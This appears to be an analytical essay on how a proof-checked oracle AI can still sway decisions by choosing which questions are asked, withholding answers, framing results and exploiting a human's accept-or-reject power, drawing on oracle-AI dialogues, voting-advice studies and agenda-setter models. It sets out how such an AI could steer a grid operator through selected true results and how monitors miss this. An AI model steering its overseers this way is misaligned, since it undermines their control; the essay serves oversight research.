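# How an AI can influence decisions by proposing questions and explaining results when every answer is checked

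## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

One way to use a powerful AI without trusting its goals is to accept only answers that come with evidence a simple program can check. This is one of a family of proposals known as oracle AI. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, define an oracle as an AI system that only answers questions, and so affects the world only through the people who use it. They repeat the standard worry that a capable oracle could manipulate those people through its answers. Requiring proof stops the AI from manipulating people with false answers, but it may still influence which questions they ask, how they divide a problem into parts and how they understand the results. Any of these can change a decision even when every answer is correct.

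A *certificate* is the evidence attached to an answer, and the *checker* is the small trusted program that accepts or rejects it. A *certified result* is a precisely stated claim whose certificate the checker has accepted. The *decision maker* is the person or group that acts on certified results. The *proposer*, here usually the AI, suggests the questions. The *agenda* is the set of questions, with their order and grouping. *Decomposition* means dividing a problem into parts that people or machines answer separately and then combine. *Influence outside the certificate* is the effect the AI can have on a decision through questions, decomposition and explanation while every certified result stays correct.

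### Why nobody needs to trust the author of a proof

Suppose a stranger claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and gives the factors 83 and 97 as evidence. Those factors are a certificate, because anyone can multiply them to confirm the claim without knowing who the stranger is or what he wants. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, while finding them takes some searching, which can be too hard for any computer on Earth when the number has many hundreds of digits.

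A formal proof works in the same way at greater length. Its author writes the claim in an artificial language with a fixed grammar, then writes a list of lines. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The checker tests each line in order and accepts the proof if every line passes and the last one is the claim. It needs no information about why the proof works or where it came from. The work of checking grows roughly with the length of the proof, whereas a blind search through all strings of just 100 binary digits would involve about 10^30 candidates.

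A system meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small program can check its proofs independently, as *Generative Logic* (2025) explains. Most of the recent AI work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose checker is called the kernel. No human reviewed any of the proofs in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026). Trust in its mathematical claims rests on the kernel and the statement being proved, not on the model or "the fluency of its explanation".

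Proof checking suits language models well because they are good at producing plausible proofs but bad at guaranteeing them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that this weakness does no harm here, since the kernel rejects incorrect attempts. A checker may also reject a correct certificate, but in the terms of *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), this reduces coverage and not soundness, because the user loses an answer without receiving a false one. *Provably safe systems* (2023) bases its whole case for mathematical proof as a means of control on the point that even the most powerful artificial general intelligence cannot prove an incorrect theorem. All of this assumes a sound checker, but checkers are software and can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) documents the repair of a kernel bug that could have let a malicious program get any theorem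 accepted, even a false one.

### The Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle

How much use is left in an AI under such strict conditions? Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, approached the matter through a dialogue. Alice proposes tighter and tighter restrictions on an AI, and Bob looks for the hole in each. (The second half carries a "work in progress" mark and reads like notes, so a reader has to fill in some of the reasoning.)

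Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it is safe only if its designers can give it the stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to write down formally. He also doubts that she has gained much, because an oracle that can write the code for an AI that acts in the world is as useful as that AI and no easier to build safely. So Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob thinks the AI might alter the radio waves through the currents in its own transistors. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but he says it can still manipulate the human. She hides the existence of humans from it, and he answers that it may deduce a lot from its own code. She cuts the answer down to a few bits. Bob points out that when an answer arrives is also a signal, so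 she fixes the timing.

By now the AI can say very little, and Alice wants to ask it which of two policies would better avert the danger from AI. Bob objects because nobody can check the answer, not because of leaks. On a question this important, he argues, an AI with the wrong goals could use even one bit to steer the future towards a hostile AI.

Alice's final version drops questions of that kind. The AI may only output proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, within Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for mathematics. A verifier reads the proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this system might work but says that it is, unfortunately, now useless.

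Alice protests that they could ask about the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Bob grants that such a box would put some fields decades ahead, but not his own. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation for research on AI safety, "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". Once the researchers there know exactly which theorem they want, they almost always learn soon afterwards whether it holds, and Bob thinks the box would have put them ahead by a week or perhaps a month.

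Alice then asks to let the AI suggest theorems. It could show them the outline of an AI design and prove something about it. This alarms Bob again, because the AI would have regained "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence how people build later AIs, even if every theorem were true and every proof valid.

"Useless" is a harsh judgment, because Bob asks whether the box could save the world and his evidence is the working experience of one institute. Many fields have well-posed questions that people wrote down long ago. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presents ten AI-generated results that each resolve a long-standing open problem or make substantial progress on one. But the trade-off in the dialogue holds even by a less demanding standard than Bob's. Where people don't yet know what to ask, giving an AI whose answers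 are checked more freedom to propose questions makes it both more useful and more influential.

### The case for an oracle that only answers

Defenders of the answer-only design argue that it keeps the AI from sending a message of its own. If people write the question and it has exactly one correct answer, the AI can only return that answer or return nothing.

A valid proof can still be used to influence whoever reads it. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the alignment researcher Christiano imagines a hostile genie in a bottle with a filter that passes only valid solutions. The genie could hide a coded threat in a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since a theorem has many valid proofs and the genie chooses which one to give. A commenter on the post describes the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". Christiano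 therefore keeps the proof hidden and has the filter report only whether the genie succeeded, always after a fixed delay of ten minutes.

A series of yes-or-no answers can spell out a proof. The questioner asks whether a proof of length 1 exists, then one of length 2, and so on until the filter reports a success. The questioner then asks whether there is a proof of this length that begins with 0, then one that begins with 1, then one that begins with 10, and so on. A new genie handles each question. The questioner ends up with the shortest proof that the genies could find and, among those of that length, the first in alphabetical order, so no genie selects the proof. This takes about two questions for each binary digit, though Christiano says that a cleverer version needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long.

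The scheme's weakness is that a "no" answer means only that the genie supplied no proof, and a genie may withhold a proof it has. Christiano relied on rewards and punishments to prevent this. Readers objected that the genies might cooperate without any contact, and he later added a note that the scheme does not work.

Interactive proofs, a tool from complexity theory, partly solve this problem. A powerful prover exchanges messages with a verifier that has limited computing power, and the verifier picks its challenges at random so that the prover cannot prepare for them. A prover who defends a false claim will almost certainly contradict itself. In principle, the method works for every problem that a computer could solve using memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, however long the computation would run. That includes claims of the form "no proof of this length exists",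 so the verifier can catch a false "no" as well as a false "yes".

The AI can still choose which questions to answer. By withholding some answers it could give, it may lead its questioners to drop one line of inquiry and take up another, and so guide them towards a plan of its choosing. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a copy of the same dialogue, noted that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. People could guard against this by deciding in advance which question follows each response, but they would need to know most of the plan before they began, which is close to Bob's complaint. The answer-only oracle might well design hardware to a specification, but somebody has to be able to write that specification.

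Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, describes a worry in his research group at Stanford that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim and trust the output. He proposes dividing the labour: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fills hundreds of pages, but the theorem fits on one line. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If the proof is in Lean, a person has to confirm only that the formal statement expresses that theorem.

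Miranda's essay is an argument and reports no experiment, but its central claim is hard to dispute, because checking a one-line translation takes far less work than checking the pages behind it. He acknowledges that people who read shallowly will read statements shallowly too, and he thinks a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all. He says he does not know whether machines might one day learn to ask the right questions for us.

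His rule works less well once the AI writes the questions. A person can compare a formal statement with its intended meaning because both are available. To judge whether the AI asked the right question, they also need some idea of the questions nobody proposed, which the AI may have had reasons to leave out. Careful inspection is much less likely to reveal a missing question than a bad one.

### From problem to decision

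Between a practical problem and a decision that rests on certified results lie six steps.

| Step | What happens | Does the certificate cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The proposer picks the questions, their order and their grouping | No |
| Divide | The proposer splits large questions into parts and plans how to combine the answers | No |
| **Prove** | The AI finds the answers and writes a certificate for each | **Yes** |
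| Check | The checker accepts or rejects each certificate | No; people have to trust the checker |
| Explain | The AI or a person puts the certified results into ordinary language | No |
| Decide | The decision maker acts | No |

OpenAI's ten results are a real example of most of this path. According to the announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of the model Astra found the arguments, and people then prepared the manuscripts with the same model's help. Astra afterwards formalised each argument in a Lean certificate, and OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking. A sceptic can run the certificates to check the theorems without trusting Astra, but the kernel does not check the narration. Willison (2026), writing on his link blog, noticed that OpenAI also did not say on how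 many problems the model had spent a similar sum and failed. That number does not affect the validity of the certificates, so it hardly matters to a mathematician who wants the theorems, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding how far to rely on the model.

### Two assumptions and a running example

To study the uncovered steps by themselves, it helps to assume that a formal statement means what people take it to mean. In practice, the formal statement can differ from the intended one. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI that works on Fermat's Last Theorem and wrongly allows the numbers to be zero. Since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, it can then produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. Such errors can also be systematic. In the case studies in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), AI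 agents tended to weaken what they had to prove if the checker would then accept a proof, and the paper concludes that human experts must audit the statements. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* compares the result to a misleading story told with true statistics.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it advises users to write the statement themselves in a trusted environment, then use a tool called comparator to confirm that the submitted proof establishes that exact statement. Even then, it lists human error and misleading presentation of the statement among the remaining risks. Research programmes such as the one set out in *Intent Formalization* (2026) aim, partly with help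 from AI, to narrow the gap between what a formal statement says and what it seems to say. If they closed that gap completely, any influence the AI still had would have to come from somewhere else, and better specifications of individual questions would not remove it.

The other assumption is that each question has a single answer, yes or no, which the checker can settle. This is also false in general, and Miranda mentions Gödel's discovery that some true statements have no proof. The assumption closes the loophole in Christiano's story of the genie, where the AI could choose among many correct answers, by leaving it only one.

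In a small invented example, the operator of an electricity grid must install one of two automatic controllers, A or B. Engineers can state twelve desirable properties precisely enough for the checker, such as "restores normal frequency within a minute after the largest power station fails" or "never disconnects a hospital". Four of the twelve hold only for A, four only for B, and four for both. The operator has time to consider three properties and lets the AI propose them. For each one, the AI must supply certificates for both controllers, so the operator learns whether each has the property. The operator knows that there are twelve properties but not which controller has which.

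No certificate will pass for a false claim, such as that B has a property it lacks. But the AI can propose three of the properties that only A has, or three that only B has, and the checker will accept every result in both cases.

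## Choosing which questions are asked

Suppose the grid operator follows a simple rule: install whichever controller has more of the three properties, and toss a coin if they tie. The operator takes each certified answer at face value and doesn't wonder why the AI proposed these three properties and left out nine. (A more suspicious operator could do better, as a later section explains.)

Of the twelve properties, four belong only to A, four only to B and four to both. There are 220 ways to choose three of the twelve. The table shows how often each score comes up.

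| What the AI proposes | Number of sets | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three A-only properties | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Two A-only, one shared | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| Two A-only, one B-only | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| One A-only, two shared | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| One A-only, one B-only, one shared | 64 | 2 | 2 |
| Three shared | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| One B-only, two shared | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| Two B-only, one A-only | 24 | 1 | 2 |
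| Two B-only, one shared | 24 | 1 | 3 |
| Three B-only properties | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Of the possible sets, 76 favour A, 76 favour B and 68 end in a tie. If the operator drew three properties at random, each controller would win about 35% of the time and, with ties settled by a coin toss, would have exactly a 50% chance of being installed. An AI that knows the answers can instead choose three properties that guarantee the installation of whichever controller it prefers. It can also make the result look decisive, even though the two controllers are evenly matched. A score of three to nil for A comes up in fewer than 2% of random draws, but the AI can produce it every time.

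To do this, the AI has to know the answers before it proposes the questions. This is a mild requirement, because the same AI has to find the proofs anyway and can work through all twelve properties in private first. Partial knowledge also helps. If the AI knows just one property that only A has, proposes it, and picks the other two at random from the remaining eleven, A wins 60% of the time, ties 29% and loses 11%. A then has about a 75% chance of being installed.

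The controllers don't have to be evenly matched. If B alone has nine of the twelve properties and A alone has the other three, a random draw would favour B in 192 of the 220 possible sets of three, but the AI can still propose A's three properties and report that A wins by three to nil. If A has just one property that B lacks and shares two others with B, the AI can propose those three and A wins by three to two, whatever B would have scored on the other nine. The AI can't make A win if A has nothing that B lacks, but it can propose three shared properties, which hides B's advantage and leaves the choice to the coin.

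Asking more questions gives the operator only limited protection. In the original example, the AI could show an operator with time for eight properties the four that only A has and the four that both options share, and A would win eight to four. With eleven, the AI could leave out one property that only B has, and A would still win eight to seven. Only the full list of twelve gives a tie. A large margin is harder to produce when the operator considers more than eight properties, so longer agendas help an operator who would act only on a large difference.

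A real operator wouldn't count all properties equally. Someone who cares far more about hospitals than anything else will ask about hospitals, and the AI can't prevent that. The AI has more influence when the operator has no firm view of what matters, or when the AI also wrote the list of twelve properties. In that case, it could fill the list with slight variants of one test that A passes.

### Power through what nobody raises

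In the 1950s and early 1960s, political scientists argued about who ran American cities. One school studied whose proposals succeeded in contested decisions. In New Haven it examined urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found that different people were most influential in each. Critics replied in 1962 that this method can't detect a second face of power, which people exercise by keeping a matter from coming up for decision, so that everyone else votes only on safe issues. The critics called this "nondecision-making".

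An auditor of the grid operator would face the same difficulty, because the file would contain only three questions, six valid certificates and a decision that followed the operator's own rule. The AI's influence came from the nine properties that don't appear in the file, so rechecking the certificates would not reveal it.

The critics' idea has always been hard to study because it concerns things that never happened. In a city, a researcher can at least look for people whose grievance never reached the council. But if an AI leaves out a question that nobody else has thought of, there are no such people to look for. The counts above are possible only because engineers wrote down all twelve properties in advance.

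In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) applies the study of power to AI. He argues that one agent can have power over another by affecting how well the other's life goes, changing the other's options, or influencing what the other believes and wants. Computer systems both remove and add options. Copyright software can make it impossible to share a file, and an image generator can block requests for a celebrity's face. A social network adds an option when it suggests a new contact, as does an advertisement for a job the reader would not otherwise have found.

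A proposer's influence depends as much on the options it creates as on those it removes, although most discussion of influence by omission concerns removal. When an AI gives three good questions to an operator who had no idea what to ask, the operator can't have the help without the influence. Yudkowsky's Alice was in the same position when she wanted the AI to suggest theorems.

Lazar asks whether those who hold power use it for good ends, through proper procedures and with the authority to do so; he doesn't regard power as bad in itself. Certificates don't directly settle any of these questions, because they establish facts about controllers but not who had the standing to decide which facts would count. He also offers a rough test for when a system itself holds power rather than serving as someone's tool: it can substantially affect a person, it could have done otherwise, and no other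 agent effectively controls it. The AI in the grid example meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how much control the operator's right to reject a question provides, which the next section discusses.

Questions about A and B assume that the choice is between A and B. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, examines how a system helps settle what a decision is about before anyone makes it. For example, need may become a predicted cost in a welfare office, and merit may become a score in a school. By the time a person chooses, some futures look realistic and others are no longer considered. Ji calls this the illusion of opting and argues that it can arise even when people have plenty of options.

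Ji's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. He opens with two cases. In one, a chatbot promised a security guard in Guangdong a publishing contract that didn't exist. Because that promise was false, the case is weak evidence about an AI whose every claim is true. The other case is more relevant because nobody lies in it. A student picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also reorganising the entry-level jobs the degree leads to.

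The grid version would be a third controller, C, with all twelve properties. If the AI never mentions C, the operator will compare A with B, read six correct certificates and install the worse machine. Adding more controllers to the list wouldn't necessarily help if the AI adds them.

### The measured case: voting advice websites

The closest measured example of how much the choice of questions matters comes from websites that tell people which political party agrees with them most. A user says whether they agree with thirty or more statements, such as "Gay couples should be allowed to adopt children", and the site finds the party whose own positions are closest to those answers. The Dutch site Stemwijzer had 2.6 million users in 2002, about a quarter of the electorate.

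Voting advice sites resemble the grid example because a site can match every answer correctly and still give different advice depending on which statements it includes. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) studied how much the advice varies, using material from a Belgian site, Doe De Stemtest. Political scientists from four universities had shortlisted 50 statements for the 2007 election. They had balanced the list across issues, avoided left-wing or right-wing wording and obtained the parties' answers. A telephone survey then put all 50 statements to a random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians.

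The real site used 36 statements. There are about 937 billion ways to choose 36 from 50, so the researchers drew 500,000 of them at random. For each selection, they ran all 1,000 people's answers through a simulated website and recorded which party was closest to each person. Only the selection of statements changed between runs.

The Christian democrats, in alliance with a smaller party, were the best match for 5% of people under one selection of questions and 32% under another. The share ranged from 0.3% to 23% for the liberal alliance and from 4% to 26% for the far-right Vlaams Belang. The averages and standard deviations show how common such swings were.

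| Party or alliance | Average share of advice | Standard deviation | Share of the real vote, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists (SP.A-Spirit) | 39.2% | 7.2 points | 16.3% |
| Christian democrats (CD&V-N-VA) | 16.0% | 4.1 points | 29.6% |
| Far right (Vlaams Belang) | 12.5% | 3.6 points | 19.0% |
| Liberals (VLD-Vivant) | 6.8% | 3.9 points | 18.8% |
| Greens (Groen!) | 3.8% | 2.5 points | 6.3% |

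Most selections fell fairly close to the average. The Christian democrats' share followed a roughly normal distribution, so about two thirds of selections would have given them between 12% and 20%. A share of 32% is almost four standard deviations above the average, and a normal distribution produces a value that high about once in 20,000 draws. The selection that Doe De Stemtest used was also near the average for every party. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that the builders of such sites favour any party, but much better evidence that a builder could do so by choosing the questions.

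It probably understates that, because a person or an AI choosing on purpose could search for the extreme selections, and the most extreme of 937 billion possible selections must be at least as extreme as the most extreme of 500,000. The selections were also very similar, since each contained 36 of the same 50 statements and any two therefore shared at least 22. An AI that picks three questions from twelve, or thirty from the thousands that someone could ask, has far more freedom to make its selections differ.

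The shortlist matters as well as the selection from it. On average the socialists were the best match for 39% of people, more than twice their share of the vote. Part of that gap arises because people also vote out of habit, loyalty or tactics. But Walgrave and colleagues think any batch of statements has a built-in tendency to favour certain parties, and that a different batch might favour others. Making an AI pick at random from its own shortlist would leave that tendency in place.

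The researchers repeated the exercise, this time giving a statement more weight in a party's score if the party's manifesto devoted more space to the issue. The average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points, because including or dropping a heavily weighted statement moves the result further. The choice of questions should likewise have more influence on a grid operator who gives some properties more weight than others, as long as the AI can guess the weights.

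### The same voters on two websites

The Belgian websites were imaginary, but Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel had compared two real Dutch ones, Stemwijzer and Kieskompas, at the 2006 election. According to Walgrave and colleagues' account of the comparison, Stemwijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of a group of citizens, and Kieskompas recommended it to 12% of the same group. For the Christian Democrats the figures were 13% and 21%, and for the Christian Union 9% and 17%. Only 43% of the people who used both sites got the same advice from each.

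Walgrave and colleagues call the statements the most probable cause of the different advice, but the sites may also calculate matches in different ways. *The design effects of voting advice applications* compared calculation methods using the answers of real Stemwijzer users, and found that the advice depended strongly on the method. The 57% of people who got different advice therefore give at most a rough idea of how much a site's whole design matters. The Belgian simulation better isolates the effect of which statements are selected.

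Advice from a single site also changed over time. Stemwijzer recommended the Christian Democrats in 11% of its advice in 2002, 3% in 2003 and 15% in 2006. Walgrave and colleagues doubt that Dutch parties and voters changed that much in four years. They are probably right about the drop from 2002 to 2003, though different people may have used the site each time, and nobody held users' opinions constant.

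Later work suggests that some of these effects follow a pattern. Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *A perfect match?*, examined how often the Belgian site matched voters with the parties nearest to them on a left-right scale. When the selection contained more left-right statements, more voters on both the left and the right were matched with parties on their own side. The same change also helped parties with more extreme positions on that scale. Parties did worse when the site included more statements about issues salient to them.

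A proposer may therefore not need to know the answer to each question, because a general rule about which kinds of question favour which option can be enough. Even an honest proposer can't simply pick a neutral set of questions. A site that adds left-right statements to match voters better on that scale also helps the parties at its ends. Somebody has to decide which matters more, because this can't be calculated from the answers.

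### How far the voting studies apply to AI

The arithmetic is the safest part to generalize. If a decision depends on a count or weighted sum of correct answers, and someone else selects the questions, their selection can change the decision even though every answer is correct. This holds for political statements, properties of controllers and mathematical results, whether a person or a machine selects the questions.

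The Belgian percentages can't be used to estimate how much an AI could influence decisions by proposing questions. They come from one country, one set of statements and a contest among several parties, and the researchers wanted tests in two-party systems. An AI proposing questions about a power grid could have much more influence, or much less if one controller is better on almost everything and the operator asks enough questions.

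Motives also differ. The builders of these sites want statements that are relevant, varied and able to distinguish the parties. *The content and formulation of statements in VAAs*, by Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave, describes how many of them have published guidelines. Some also let the parties veto statements or negotiate the wording, which has effects that a later section covers. The builders don't systematically check which parties a selection will favour. An AI with a goal of its own might do that check before proposing anything, and the options it compares have no representatives who could complain.

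Finally, these studies measured advice, which is only part of what influences a voter. Walgrave and colleagues note that earlier research had concluded the sites don't matter a lot for most voters. Someone choosing a party has a lifetime of other information. An operator choosing between two unfamiliar controllers may have little except the certified results, and so may follow the advice more closely than a voter would. This is plausible, but the voting studies can't confirm it.

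### Who chooses the questions in AI research in 2026

So far, this report has assumed that the AI controls the questions. The best evidence of how much control AI systems really have comes from AI research, where companies have begun to publish figures on how they divide the work between people and machines. Almost all of these figures come from the companies themselves.

When OpenAI reported progress towards automating its own research in September 2026, it said that people still set its research priorities. Those priorities are only the top level of the agenda, and thousands of smaller choices lie between a research priority and a finished experiment.

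In the same month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. The figures appear in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Some of the coverage used stronger words, such as Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A reader could easily take "leads" or "drives" to mean that Claude decides what to study.

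The definitions are narrower. Anthropic used a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. AI identifies the problem itself only at AL5, which Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached in any of the work it measured. By Anthropic's account, then, people still supply the problem in all of that work, including the 26%.

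A high-level prompt still leaves many decisions to the AI. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps failing. Claude may then decide which causes to consider, which to test first and when to stop looking, so it sets all the questions below the researcher's original one. If Claude reports that it tested four causes and found the one responsible, the researcher is in much the same position as the grid operator, who sees three properties out of twelve.

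The number of agents makes this hard to supervise. Mint reports that in August, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so they have nothing to block when an agent runs one harmless experiment and never proposes another.

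The index also tracks this change poorly. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose scale Anthropic used, has published a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. If an index gave sixty such tasks equal weight and choosing problems were one of them, handing that task over to AI completely would add less than two percentage points to the total, even though it would be one of the most important changes in how a laboratory works.

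Public benchmarks are no better for this purpose, because they usually measure how well AI answers questions that someone else has set. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, but they were checking research that people had already chosen to do.

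Anthropic came closer to measuring the choice of questions by testing whether a model or the human picked the better next step at decision points in research sessions. gentic.news, a site that summarises AI news, reports that the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. According to its summary, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and at seeing when an approach is a dead end.

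These are again the company's own results, and choosing a better next step in a session is very different from planning a better research programme. The change from 51% to 64% still matters, because deferring to the model becomes sensible once its suggestions are better than the researcher's own more often than not. The model then gradually takes over the small questions without anyone deciding that it should. Time pressure also encourages researchers to defer. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company nevertheless expects people to keep control of the direction of the work on the path it thinks it is following.

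Anthropic compiled its index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, public information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The companies therefore choose which questions about their own use of AI are answered publicly.

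METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping confidential information from other AI developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't retrace most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

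Even in mathematics, where results are public and a checker can test many of them, it is hard to tell who chose the questions. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, many with Lean proofs. A Lean proof establishes its theorem but contains no record of whether a person or the model picked it. Knowing that people posed a problem decades ago doesn't help much either, because there are far more open problems than anyone can work on, and whoever decides which to attempt is setting an agenda. To find out who chose the problems in the 722 manuscripts, a mathematician would need a list of every problem that OpenAI and its model considered, including the ones they passed over, and who suggested each.

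## What human approval of each proposal can and cannot prevent

The grid operator doesn't have to accept the AI's three questions. Anyone using an AI this way would probably insist on approving each question before the AI answers it, and each plan before anyone carries it out. A person could then block any question or plan, which seems to leave the AI little room for influence.

Approval does little to limit the AI's influence over which questions get asked, since each question it proposes may be worth asking and the operator can't reject one it never proposes. Approval looks more useful for plans, because a person can compare a plan with what would happen without it. But economists and political scientists have studied arrangements in which one side proposes and the other accepts or refuses since the 1970s, and they found that the right to refuse protects people less than it seems to.

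### One side proposes, the other accepts or refuses

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a town that votes on a public budget. An official such as a school superintendent, whom they call the agenda setter, proposes a figure. If the voters reject it, a *fallback* fixed by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The setter wants the largest possible budget, knows what the voters want and makes one proposal. If other people could put rival figures on the ballot, the town would settle on the budget preferred by the median voter, who has as many neighbours wanting more as wanting less. But only the setter can propose, so the median voter has to choose between the setter's figure and the fallback.

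The argument also applies to a single voter. Suppose an automatic controller runs one of a country's ten grid regions, and an AI proposes extending it to more. If the human operator rejects the plan, the controller keeps its one region. The operator thinks four regions would be best and dislikes a plan more the further it is above or below four. The AI wants the controller to run as many regions as possible.

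The fallback is three regions away from the operator's ideal. The operator therefore accepts a plan for *x* regions whenever |*x* − 4| ≤ |1 − 4| = 3, which means any plan from one region to seven. The AI proposes seven and the operator agrees, although every number from two to six would have suited the operator better. (At seven the operator is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal count indifference as a yes. An operator who insisted on some improvement would get six.)

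The same calculation for other fallbacks shows how much depends on them.

| Regions under the fallback | Plans the operator accepts | Result when the AI wants more | Distance from the operator's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 2 |

When the fallback is below the operator's ideal, removing one region from it gives the AI one more region. In the last row, the controller already has more than the operator wants, and the AI leaves things as they are.

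The fallback can also be an event, such as the old control software failing. If that were about to happen, and the operator considered the resulting blackouts as bad as a plan six regions away from the ideal, the operator would accept a plan for all ten. Romer and Rosenthal make the same point with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition, provided a new bridge is worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, their three voters approve a budget that all three think is too large.

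### What the operator is sure of

Approval guarantees the operator an outcome no worse than the fallback, by the operator's own judgment. This is valuable when the fallback is tolerable, because it rules out every plan the operator can recognise as a disaster. But a plan for seven regions is as far from the operator's ideal as the fallback of one region, so the operator gains nothing from the AI's help and the AI takes the whole benefit of having a plan. An AI that wanted only five regions would have proposed five and left the operator better off. The operator's loss therefore depends on what the AI wants, and approval only limits how large that loss can be.

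The guarantee also depends on what the operator believes when approving a plan. Certificates prevent false claims about what a plan does, but they don't ensure that the operator accurately judges the fallback, which is to keep the present arrangement. An operator who thinks that arrangement is worse than it is will find more plans acceptable, and may approve one that is worse than changing nothing.

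Stricter approval rules can strengthen the proposer. Romer and Rosenthal show that most voters may be better off when the setter can impose some tax without asking them. If the whole budget needs approval, rejecting it leaves the town with no service, so the setter can get a very high budget approved. They raised the same concern about "zero-base" budgeting, under which American agencies would have had to justify their programmes from nothing every five years. Similarly, a rule that shuts down every AI-run service until a person approves the next plan could put the AI in its strongest position if people have come to depend on those services.

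### The evidence from school budgets

Oregon's school districts offered a good test of the setter model. A district could raise a certain amount without a vote but needed voters' approval for anything more. This fallback amount was roughly a base tied to the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. Fallbacks therefore varied widely for reasons present-day officials couldn't influence, and many districts had a fallback of zero. Under the model, districts with a low base should spend more than similar districts with a high one.

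Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) report in *If at First You Don't Succeed* that earlier studies of these districts explained spending significantly better when they accounted for the fallback. The threat was strongest where the fallback was too small to keep the schools open. In some districts voters refused to give in, and the schools closed for several months. These closures showed that the threat was real, though they were rare, as the model would predict.

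Ladha and colleagues studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. Officials could hold another vote after a defeat. Voters passed the first proposal in 69 districts, the second in 25, the third in 13 and the fourth in four. The results supported the setter model with one important change, because officials and voters both knew less than it assumed. Officials misjudged what voters would accept, and the researchers found no sign that they learned from a defeat. Voters underestimated the state aid their schools would receive, which made the fallback look worse than it was and raised spending.

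*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a later study of Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986, also found that large districts used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closure to get larger budgets than voters wanted. But districts with low fallbacks may differ from those with high ones in other ways that affect spending, even after researchers adjust for income and the number of pupils.

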